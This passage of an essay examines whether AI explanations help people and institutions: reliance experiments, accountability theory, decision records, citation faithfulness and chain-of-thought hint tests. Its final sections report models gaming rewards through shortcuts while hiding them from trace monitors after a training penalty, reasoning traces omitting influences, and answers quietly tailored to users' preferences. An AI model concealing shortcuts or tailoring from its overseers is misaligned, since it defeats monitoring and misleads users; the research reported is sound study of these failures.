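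Counting correct decisions can also hide the damage. If people with explanations had accepted only 11 of the wrong answers, they would have made 85 correct decisions, three more than without explanations, but the gap would still have fallen from 47.5 points to 40. Because the system is usually right, almost anything that makes people accept more of its answers will improve their results, even if they accept them blindly. Researchers call this the *blind-adherence paradox*.

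### What the experiments found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of how often people choose correctly between options. People who had AI advice with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had AI advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. An explanation would thus move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the studies with the most serious risk of bias reported the largest effect (0.28), while those with a low risk found 0.05, which could be due to chance.

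Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The choice of method greatly affects what a company can leave out of an explanation, but there is little evidence that it affects how well people decide.

The more informative experiments report results for right and wrong advice separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether people became better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of participants' decisions rose by about three percentage points, but they did not clearly get better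 at telling right advice from wrong.

These people trusted the AI too little overall. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its advice, but even with explanations they scored about 65%. A push towards accepting the advice therefore helped them, but it would have done harm if the AI had been less accurate than its users.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, seeing them did not change what people did. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model,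 so they could share its mistakes. A human moderator might be misled in the same way if shown that a post's text and image had both triggered a warning.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues, also preregistered, was a harder test. Theta was right only half the time, and the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Some of Theta's answers came with links to sources:

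| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gaps are negative because the trick questions led people to accept more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

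Other recent studies, using different tasks, mostly found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on its predictions without improving their average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents, and explanations made them worse at noticing wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of the steps an AI agent had taken. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

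Explanations can be a problem for laws that rely on a human reviewer. An explanation attached to a fraud score may make the reviewer quicker to confirm a wrongful suspension and more confident that it was right.

### When explanations helped people catch errors

The clearest success comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. People who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. The people with explanations followed the model on 89.2% of the questions it got right. They also corrected 47.5% of its errors, more than any other group but still less than half.

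The LSAT probably suits explanations because a reader can check an argument against the text of the question. Someone judging a used car can read that low mileage justifies the price, but can't look up the right price to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes earlier failures of explanations to tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task without help.

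Explanations can also help people notice errors. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this one, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A more fluent model would contradict itself less often, and its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

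Sources help people judge an answer only if the sources are sound and people read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been better at such questions anyway. Still, a reader who opened the links under Google's false summaries about the two German publishers would have found that none of them supported the claim.

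A suspended driver is better able to judge a detailed notice than most of these participants were to judge the explanations they saw, because the driver can check it against what they know about their own trips. The experiments on used cars and trivia may therefore underestimate how much a specific explanation helps the person affected by a decision.

### Explaining a lost court case

In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of what explanations do to people who lose. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release, gives these results on seven-point scales:

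| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The headline overstates this a little. The middle of the scale is 4, so explanations moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, and on average they still leaned towards making an appeal. Participants were also imagining a case, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected individuals whose real cases went through them.

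Fewer appeals could be good for both the losers and the court if explanations persuade people to drop hopeless cases, which take time and money to pursue. But explanations could also persuade people to accept mistaken rulings, which is the same harm as in the invented example, where people accepted twice as many wrong answers. The published figures do not separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, so they can't show whether the added trust was well placed.

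Two of the results are reasons for caution. Explaining how the AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the recommendation itself, although a general explanation cannot reveal a mistake in one person's case. The strongest influence on trust was feeling respected, which accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust, but a court can treat someone respectfully and still get the facts wrong.

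A follow-up experiment could settle much of this by planting an error that participants could spot, such as a wrong date, in half the rulings. Good explanations would make participants who received flawed rulings more likely to appeal and the others less likely. Another group could get a polite message with no explanation, to show how much of the effect comes from politeness. A platform could run a similar check on real suspensions by having staff review random samples of those that nobody had appealed. If wrongful suspensions became more common in these samples after the platform introduced explanations, the explanations would probably be discouraging valid appeals.

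### Explanations that people are owed

Many defenders of a right to explanation would say that people are owed reasons for a decision about them, whether or not the reasons change how much they trust it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* examines several theories of why it matters that people can contest a court's decision. On a utilitarian view, it matters because it helps correct errors. Rights-based and relational theories add that letting people contest a decision respects their dignity, either as individuals who can reason for themselves or as members of a community.

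The reliance experiments cannot refute this defence, because they measure how well people use advice, and a driver who has lost their income is not evaluating advice. The driver may want to know the reason even if they don't intend to appeal, and the failure of explanations to improve the average person's estimate of used-car prices would be a poor justification for withholding it.

But the defence sets a higher standard than the argument from trust. A pleasant falsehood is enough to calm people down, but not if a company owes them an explanation out of respect, because the company is then managing their reactions instead of giving them reasons they can assess. A TikTok user who has never commented on anything therefore has a fair complaint about the notice "You commented on similar videos", even if the notice made them trust TikTok more.

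## Whether accountability requires explainability

A TikTok user who complains about a false notice will achieve little unless somebody can make TikTok answer for it. Supporters of explainable AI often claim that nobody can hold a company accountable for a system that nobody can explain. Whether they are right depends on what "accountability" means, and people now use the word for almost any quality of a well-run institution.

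In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

This definition excludes several things that people call accountability. X chose what code to publish and addressed it to nobody in particular, so the release did not by itself make X accountable. Consulting users about a planned feature is not accountability either, because the company has not yet done anything for them to judge. Bovens also holds that an actor is only providing information unless it could face consequences, which can be informal, such as bad publicity. The European Commission's case against TikTok meets the whole definition, since the Commission can demand explanations,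 question staff, judge the feed and fine the company.

The actor in that case is TikTok, not its model, because a model can't be fined or forced to resign. A company therefore has to account for conduct it has partly handed over to a model, which is difficult because its own engineers may not understand the model.

### The argument

The case for saying that accountability requires explainability has three premises:

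1. An institution is accountable only if a body with power over it can make it give reasons, and can judge them.
2. Where a model shapes the institution's conduct, those reasons include how the model reached its outputs.
3. Only an explainable model can supply them.

If all three premises are true, a company that lets an unexplainable model shape its conduct is not accountable for that conduct. Premise 1 is hard to deny because it follows from Bovens's definition. The philosopher Seth Lazar also gives a political reason for it, according to MINT Research's summary of *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, which is that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. Critics mostly dispute the other two.

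### Asking for reasons from the people in charge

Premise 2 makes the model's route to its outputs part of what an institution has to explain. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, a University of Oxford paper about governments' use of algorithms, objects that this draws attention to the model and away from the people who chose it. Officials could justify five things:

- the decision in one person's case
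- the rule or algorithm that produced it
- the choice of what the system optimises
- how, and how well, developers trained it to do that
- its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals explain individual decisions, and technical disclosures describe the algorithm. Pamuk wants officials to focus instead on the system's objective, training and social effects, and to defend them in public, which she calls a *system-level justification*.

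Her best example is the algorithm that predicted British students' A-level grades after the government cancelled exams during the pandemic. It used each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. With a counterfactual explanation, such a student would have learned only that they needed a higher class rank, which would have hidden the pattern across schools. Officials instead explained that they had designed the system to limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages, so the public could connect that design choice to its results. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned, although the algorithm had broken no law.

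People can therefore hold officials accountable without tracing how any individual grade was calculated. The case is weaker evidence about machine learning because, as Pamuk acknowledges, this algorithm did not use it. Once officials had described the method, anyone could see how a school's past results would lower an unusually good student's grade. A learned model may have a similar flaw that its developers do not know about and so cannot defend or admit.

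Pamuk also discusses a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates a child's risk of maltreatment. The county shared much of its data and invited outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. Pamuk objects that officials have never justified their goals in a forum that reaches the families concerned. Doing so would help people judge the goals, but it would not settle whether the tool's scores are biased, which is partly a question of fact.

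In a third case, the US State Department announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorism and revoke the visas of those who appeared to express it. Pamuk warns that naming the phrases that triggered a revocation would teach other students what not to say. She would rather ask how developers defined support for terrorism and how they weighed wrongful revocations against missed cases. Those are the right questions about the policy, but a student who lost a visa for quoting someone they disagreed with would also need to know that the quotation was the cause.

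Premise 2 is therefore too broad. A regulator can judge a feed's objective from internal documents and the testimony of the people who chose it, but a person disputing one decision needs to know what caused that decision. Applying Pamuk's proposal to companies also requires a regulator or court to demand the justification, because users cannot vote out TikTok's executives the way voters can remove a government.

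### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation*, a 2022 article that shares its title with the 2025 paper critical of Article 86. She bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. This ability matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods. A company that supplies most of a driver's income probably counts as such an institution, but the case is harder to make for a video feed.

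Critics reply that people need only evidence that something went wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known they had grounds to complain unless they knew why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

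Vredenburgh argues that people are owed a general description of the rule and the main reasons for it, rather than a trace of the model's calculations. Such a description can be enough to expose a serious error. For example, an Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earn their yearly income evenly. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would assume they earned $500 every fortnight, including when they were entitled to benefits because they had no work. Anyone who does seasonal work could spot the mistake from a one-sentence description of the method.

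General descriptions also address an objection about cost. Detailed explanations are useful mainly to experts, and tailoring a simple one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions can afford to describe their rules, and that experts should help people free of charge. This works well when people wrote the rules. For a neural network, someone usually has to infer the rules by fitting a simpler model, and Bordt and colleagues' experiments show that this makes it easy to choose a convenient explanation.

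Other philosophers reject the right more generally. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that the right does not exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Taylor argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

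*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) objects that giving reasons works in law largely because of its effect on the person who decides. Having to write reasons probably makes a judge think more carefully, but it has no such effect on a classifier. The paper concludes that explanations generated for users do little to improve decisions, protect due process or respect human agency, though they do make the decision-maker seem authoritative. This is a good objection to automatic notices, but it is weaker against a duty on the company to explain its choices, because a manager who expects to defend a threshold before a regulator has a reason to choose it carefully.

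### Managing without explanations

Premise 3 is that only an explainable model can supply the necessary reasons. Its critics point to several ways of controlling a system without explaining it.

The most obvious way to hold an AI system accountable without explaining it is to test its results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises the case for this before arguing against it. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that insisting on an explainable but less accurate model can harm patients. Maya Krishnan argues that comparing results across groups can reveal discrimination without examining how the model works. Behavioural audits apply the same idea to platforms. But group results do not settle individual cases. If tests show that 1% of a million removals were mistakes,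 10,000 people have good grounds for complaint, but the error rate doesn't show who they are.

*Liability without fault* avoids some of the need for reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of American product liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer made its design decisions. A similar rule could compensate wrongly suspended drivers for lost income, regardless of how the fraud model works. This would give companies a reason to reduce errors, but it would not be accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company could pay without justifying anything. The injured person still has to show that the product caused the injury, which is easy for a suspension and very hard for a feed that may have worsened someone's depression.

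A *reversed burden of proof* requires the company, rather than the person challenging it, to account for a decision. In some American discrimination cases, including those about employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group are enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain. If a platform suspended drivers from one district three times as often as others, it would have to give an innocent reason or lose the case. The drivers would not have to understand the model. The company would still need reasons, however, so it would have an incentive to use models it can explain.

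Some critics complain that explanation duties hold software to a higher standard than people. There is some support for this, since juries do not have to explain their verdicts and people are often wrong about why they decided something. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose applying the same standard to both, so that where the law would require a human to explain a decision, a company using AI should be able to explain it too. Otherwise, companies could escape the duty to explain a decision by automating it.

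That standard is less demanding than it sounds. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a court usually wants to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently. An examiner can often answer these questions by changing the inputs and running the model again. For example, to check whether race affected a loan decision, they can change only the applicant's race. If the court chooses which inputs to change, the lender also has much less freedom to pick a flattering explanation.

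This method is limited because an examiner cannot easily change only a person's gender in a photograph, and because a model without access to race may still use shopping habits as a proxy for it. To test for that, the company may need to hold data on race, which it should not use in its decisions.

Premise 3 is false if "explainable" means that someone can read the model, but much more plausible if it means that a court or regulator can get answers about the system's behaviour and check them.

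### Why accurate models can produce bad decisions

Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes should still want explanations, because a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well people decide with its help. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without advice, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given 85% accurate advice did worse and spent less time on the task than those given 75% accurate advice.

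These results show that users can fail to benefit from an accurate model or become careless when using it, but they do not show that explanations help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have made little difference in experiments, and suggests this is because they have not given people any real understanding. That may be right, but his argument then relies partly on better explanations that do not yet exist.

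Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes is more convincing. A company that knows why its model failed can look for similar failures and fix the cause, so its decisions may improve over time. An explainable model that starts out slightly less accurate could therefore do better in the long run. But he accepts that if an opaque system still gives better results once we count all these effects, a concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

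He then suggests explaining the decision instead of the model. One health insurer uses a model to approve straightforward claims automatically. Staff assess the rest without the model, so they can give their own reasons for every refusal. A ride-hailing company could likewise use a model to choose which accounts to review, and have a person who cannot see the risk score decide each case from the trip records.

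Having a human reviewer decide each suspension would give suspended drivers a real explanation, but the model that selects drivers for review could still cause harm. If it selected drivers from one district more often, those drivers would face more reviews and probably more suspensions, even if the reviewer had a good reason for each suspension. A regulator would still have to examine how the model selects drivers.

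### What a decision record must preserve

Nobody can rerun a decision if the company has thrown away the inputs. A human manager can often remember why they refused an application, but software keeps only what its designers set it up to record. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), by an independent researcher, sets out what a record needs so that someone who was not there can explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The table applies Brandes's ten questions, with invented entries, to the removal of the cancer charity's photograph of a breast examination.

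| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The classifier put the probability of banned nudity at 0.93 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The rules allow nudity in medical images |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The photograph, without its caption |
| Who or what decided? | Software, with no human review |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Nudity rule, version 12; remove above 0.90 |
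| What was the result, and where and for how long does it apply? | Removed throughout the EU, with no end date |
| What does the decision not establish? | That the photograph is illegal |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The nudity rule remains in force |
| Can anyone repeat it? | Yes, with the stored photograph and model version 7 |
| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | The appeals team; for example, that the image is medical |

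A reader can find the mistake without understanding the classifier. The rule has a medical exception, and the caption would have shown that the exception applied, but the software never processed the caption.

Brandes also examined 25 statements of reasons from the DSA's public database, one from each of 25 platforms. A language model graded them and he checked the grades. Every statement identified the platform and the restriction, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is too small to show how common such entries are. None of the statements included information on how to challenge the decision. This does not indicate a breach, because the DSA requires that information in the notice to the user and the database has no field for it.

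A complete record can also be false. Brandes took an invented record of a divided decision and rewrote it to look unanimous, and the altered version passed all four of his automatic checks. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the altered version with a record that the decision-maker did not write, such as a log of the original votes.

### Evidence held by several companies

The records may also be spread across several companies. A marketplace's fraud check might use one supplier's model, another's identity data, a third company's servers and a threshold the marketplace set itself. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), warn that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

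Businesses that use an outside AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. The supplier may also update or replace the model later. If a seller appeals in autumn against a suspension in spring, the marketplace may be unable to reproduce the decision, even if it kept everything it sent to the supplier.

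The marketplace is best placed to prevent this because it chooses its suppliers and can require them to keep old versions and settings, whereas the seller has no contract with them. A court could encourage such requirements by refusing to accept "our supplier has deleted it" as an excuse. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that American courts can already draw conclusions against a party that should have been able to provide missing information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

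### Explainable enough

Accountability does not require a model that anyone can read, but it does require more than good average results. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes it as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", judging conduct by a standard and being able to punish it. A body's power to punish comes from the law. The rest of Olsen's description suggests four questions that it must be able to answer about the system:

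1. *What was the system meant to do?* Without this, the body has no standard for judging the company's choices.
2. *What caused this outcome?* The outcome may be one decision or a pattern across many users, depending on the complaint.
3. *What would have changed it?* This shows whether the company could have avoided the harm, and what it should now do differently.
4. *Who chose the design?* Somebody has to defend the choices and face the consequences.

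A system is explainable enough for accountability if the body can establish all four answers. The body must be able to check the company's word against documents, tests or testimony. The table applies this standard to a feed that fills up with weight-loss videos and to the charity's photograph.

| | Feed ranker | Moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What was it meant to do? | Internal goals and the weights on predicted reactions | The nudity rule, its medical exception and the examples used in training |
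| What caused the outcome? | Tests on accounts that differ in one behaviour | Reruns with parts of the photograph altered, and a search for similar training examples |
| What would have changed it? | An experiment that ignores viewing time for some users | Reruns with another threshold, or a check of the caption |
| Who chose the design? | Records of who set the weights and approved the launch | Records of who set the threshold and decided against human review |

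A platform can be held accountable for patterns in what its feed recommends without explaining the model, provided that it runs experiments on the feed and keeps the records. Regulators in the EU can already demand most of this evidence. Accounting for the recommendation of a single video is harder, because the platform could rerun the ranking only if it had saved the user's history, the competing videos and the exact model. This matters little to most users, who lose almost nothing from one recommendation.

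A court asked whether a feed contributed to a teenager's death might establish exactly why each video appeared and still not know what the teenager would have done with a different feed. A more explainable model would not remove that doubt, because the doubt is about how a person would have behaved.

For a single removal, the classifier can pass if the platform has kept the photograph, the model version and the threshold. It is most likely to fail on the cause, because examiners can only test the possibilities they think of. For example, they might cover the bare skin and add a caption when the classifier had reacted to the plain background, which many pornographic images in its training data shared. The platform could still restore the photograph, because anyone can see that it is medical. But it would not know which other harmless images the classifier was likely to remove, and a regulator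 would have little reason to believe its claim to have fixed the problem.

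## What language models say about their own answers

A moderation classifier outputs only a number, so an examiner has to guess what it reacted to and test each guess. Chatbots and AI search services seem easier to question because they output sentences, including some about their own answers. Search services attach links to their claims, and a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, text they generate while working towards an answer, and the service may show users this trace or a summary of it.

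A language model generates most of what it says about an answer the same way it generates the answer, by computing which continuations are likely. This process does not ensure that its statements about the answer match the calculations that produced the answer.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways that search services add citations. In one, the model writes the answer from what it learned in training, and software then looks for pages that match, so the cited pages had no part in the answer. In another, the service retrieves pages first and tells the model to write the answer and its citations together. A cited page may then have shaped the answer, but this is not guaranteed.

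A citation is *correct* if the cited page supports the claim. To be *faithful*, it must also point to a page that helped cause the model to make the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany could answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any retrieved page that mentions the city. That citation would be unfaithful even if the page says that Berlin is the capital, and it would also be incorrect if the page only covers Berlin's nightlife.

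Researchers have mostly measured whether models' citations are correct. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of the citations from three AI search engines were accurate. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, varied more, and GPT-5's reached 79.1%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. In another test it cites, based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The paper also found that 3–13% of the web addresses models cited were fabricated. The tests used different tasks and definitions, and all predate the models released in autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to any current product's error rate.

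A reader can check this kind of error by opening the link, although most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did.

### Where the claim came from

Opening a cited link does not show whether the model used the page. To test this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

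The planted words moved 9–15% of citations on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Wallat and colleagues had found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in a much larger model, but they did not compare their results with runs in which nothing was planted. Khan and Bhuyan made that comparison and found that one of their own measures, which had suggested rates of 79–90%, reflected only how they had selected the cases. Their test can still miss an unfaithful citation if four planted words do not move it.

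A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether Heath Ledger played the Joker. Where a claim came from matters more to a publisher whom a search summary has falsely linked to a scam. Chatbots' answers combine cited pages, search results they do not cite and facts from training, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). If the false claim came from an uncited result or from training, the publisher could persuade the owner of the cited page to correct it and still find the claim in the next summary.

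### Asking the chatbot why

Suppose the suspended driver asks the ride-hailing company's support chatbot the reason for the suspension, and it replies, "Your account showed unusual trip patterns." The fraud model, a separate system, made the decision. Unless the company has given the chatbot the driver's records, the chatbot can only produce a reason that would be plausible for any suspended driver.

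A chatbot's account of its own answer is more closely connected to its subject, but the model still composes it afterwards. It draws on the conversation so far and on its training, which included many examples of people justifying similar answers. The account may be correct, or it may be the reason a person would have given, regardless of how the model calculated the answer.

Some models decline to explain their reasoning. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 prompts designed to draw out their reasoning. GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of them, and none of the other five models did this. The researchers defined this kind of refusal after reading GPT-5's responses, which somewhat inflates the model's rate. A refusal leaves users without an explanation, but at least it does not mislead them.

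### The hint test

Reasoning traces have a better claim to be explanations because they can affect the answer. The model writes the trace first and processes it while generating the answer. But the model also makes calculations that it never writes down, and these may affect the answer more. Researchers often overlook this. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using reasoning traces treat them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

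The standard test of whether a trace is faithful has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = cases where the trace acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

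Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test well known. According to Young's (2026) summary in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers rewarded models for using the hint during training, the models used it more, but their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

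Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose full traces researchers can read. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and larger models did not clearly score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference.

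The rate also depends on the grading method. Young used two. In one, a language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint. The other first searched for keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, one model as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
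| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata mark this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for option C on other grounds passes the keyword search, but the judge may fail it. A company could therefore use the same traces to report that its model acknowledges an expert's influence 97% or 54% of the time, depending on the test.

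Users learn much less when a service hides the trace and shows only the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were not necessarily concealing the hint, since the prompt asked for an answer and not for what influenced it.

One objection to the test is that real users seldom include hints in their questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints and instead asks a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and argued plausibly for it each time. Models trained to write long reasoning traces did this less often, but still did it.

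### Answers that suit the user

Platforms have a more practical reason to care about hidden influences, because a chatbot may have access to a user's profile, emails or browser history. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models this kind of material and a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They then checked whether the answer took the side the user would prefer and whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

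The same text was sometimes part of the user's message and sometimes came from a tool, as when a chatbot looks up someone's emails. In all 15 models, when an answer suited the user, its trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded this decision less often when the model had to infer the user's preference, for instance from browsing history, than when the text stated it outright.

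These figures show that a trace with no mention of a user's emails is weak evidence that the emails made no difference. They do not prove that the models tailored every answer that took the user's side. Each question had two sides, and 43–58% of the answers took the user's, depending on the condition. Some would have done so by chance, and their traces would have had no tailoring to mention.

Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer did not reliably help. The rate of unrecorded tailoring differed depending on whether the material came from a tool or the user's message. The instruction narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the material was in the user's message.

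### What happens when training penalises the trace

If traces leave things out, a lawmaker might want companies to train models to write better ones. An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

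Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common over the course of training, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces. Anyone monitoring the traces for those terms would have reported a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

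This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. However, in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made them disappear. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A law could deliberately create the same pressure. Suppose a company uses a language model to assess drivers' appeals, and the law fines it whenever a trace mentions a driver's nationality. The cheapest way to comply would be to train the model to stop mentioning nationality in its traces. Nationality could still affect the decisions, but investigators would have lost the easiest way to notice.

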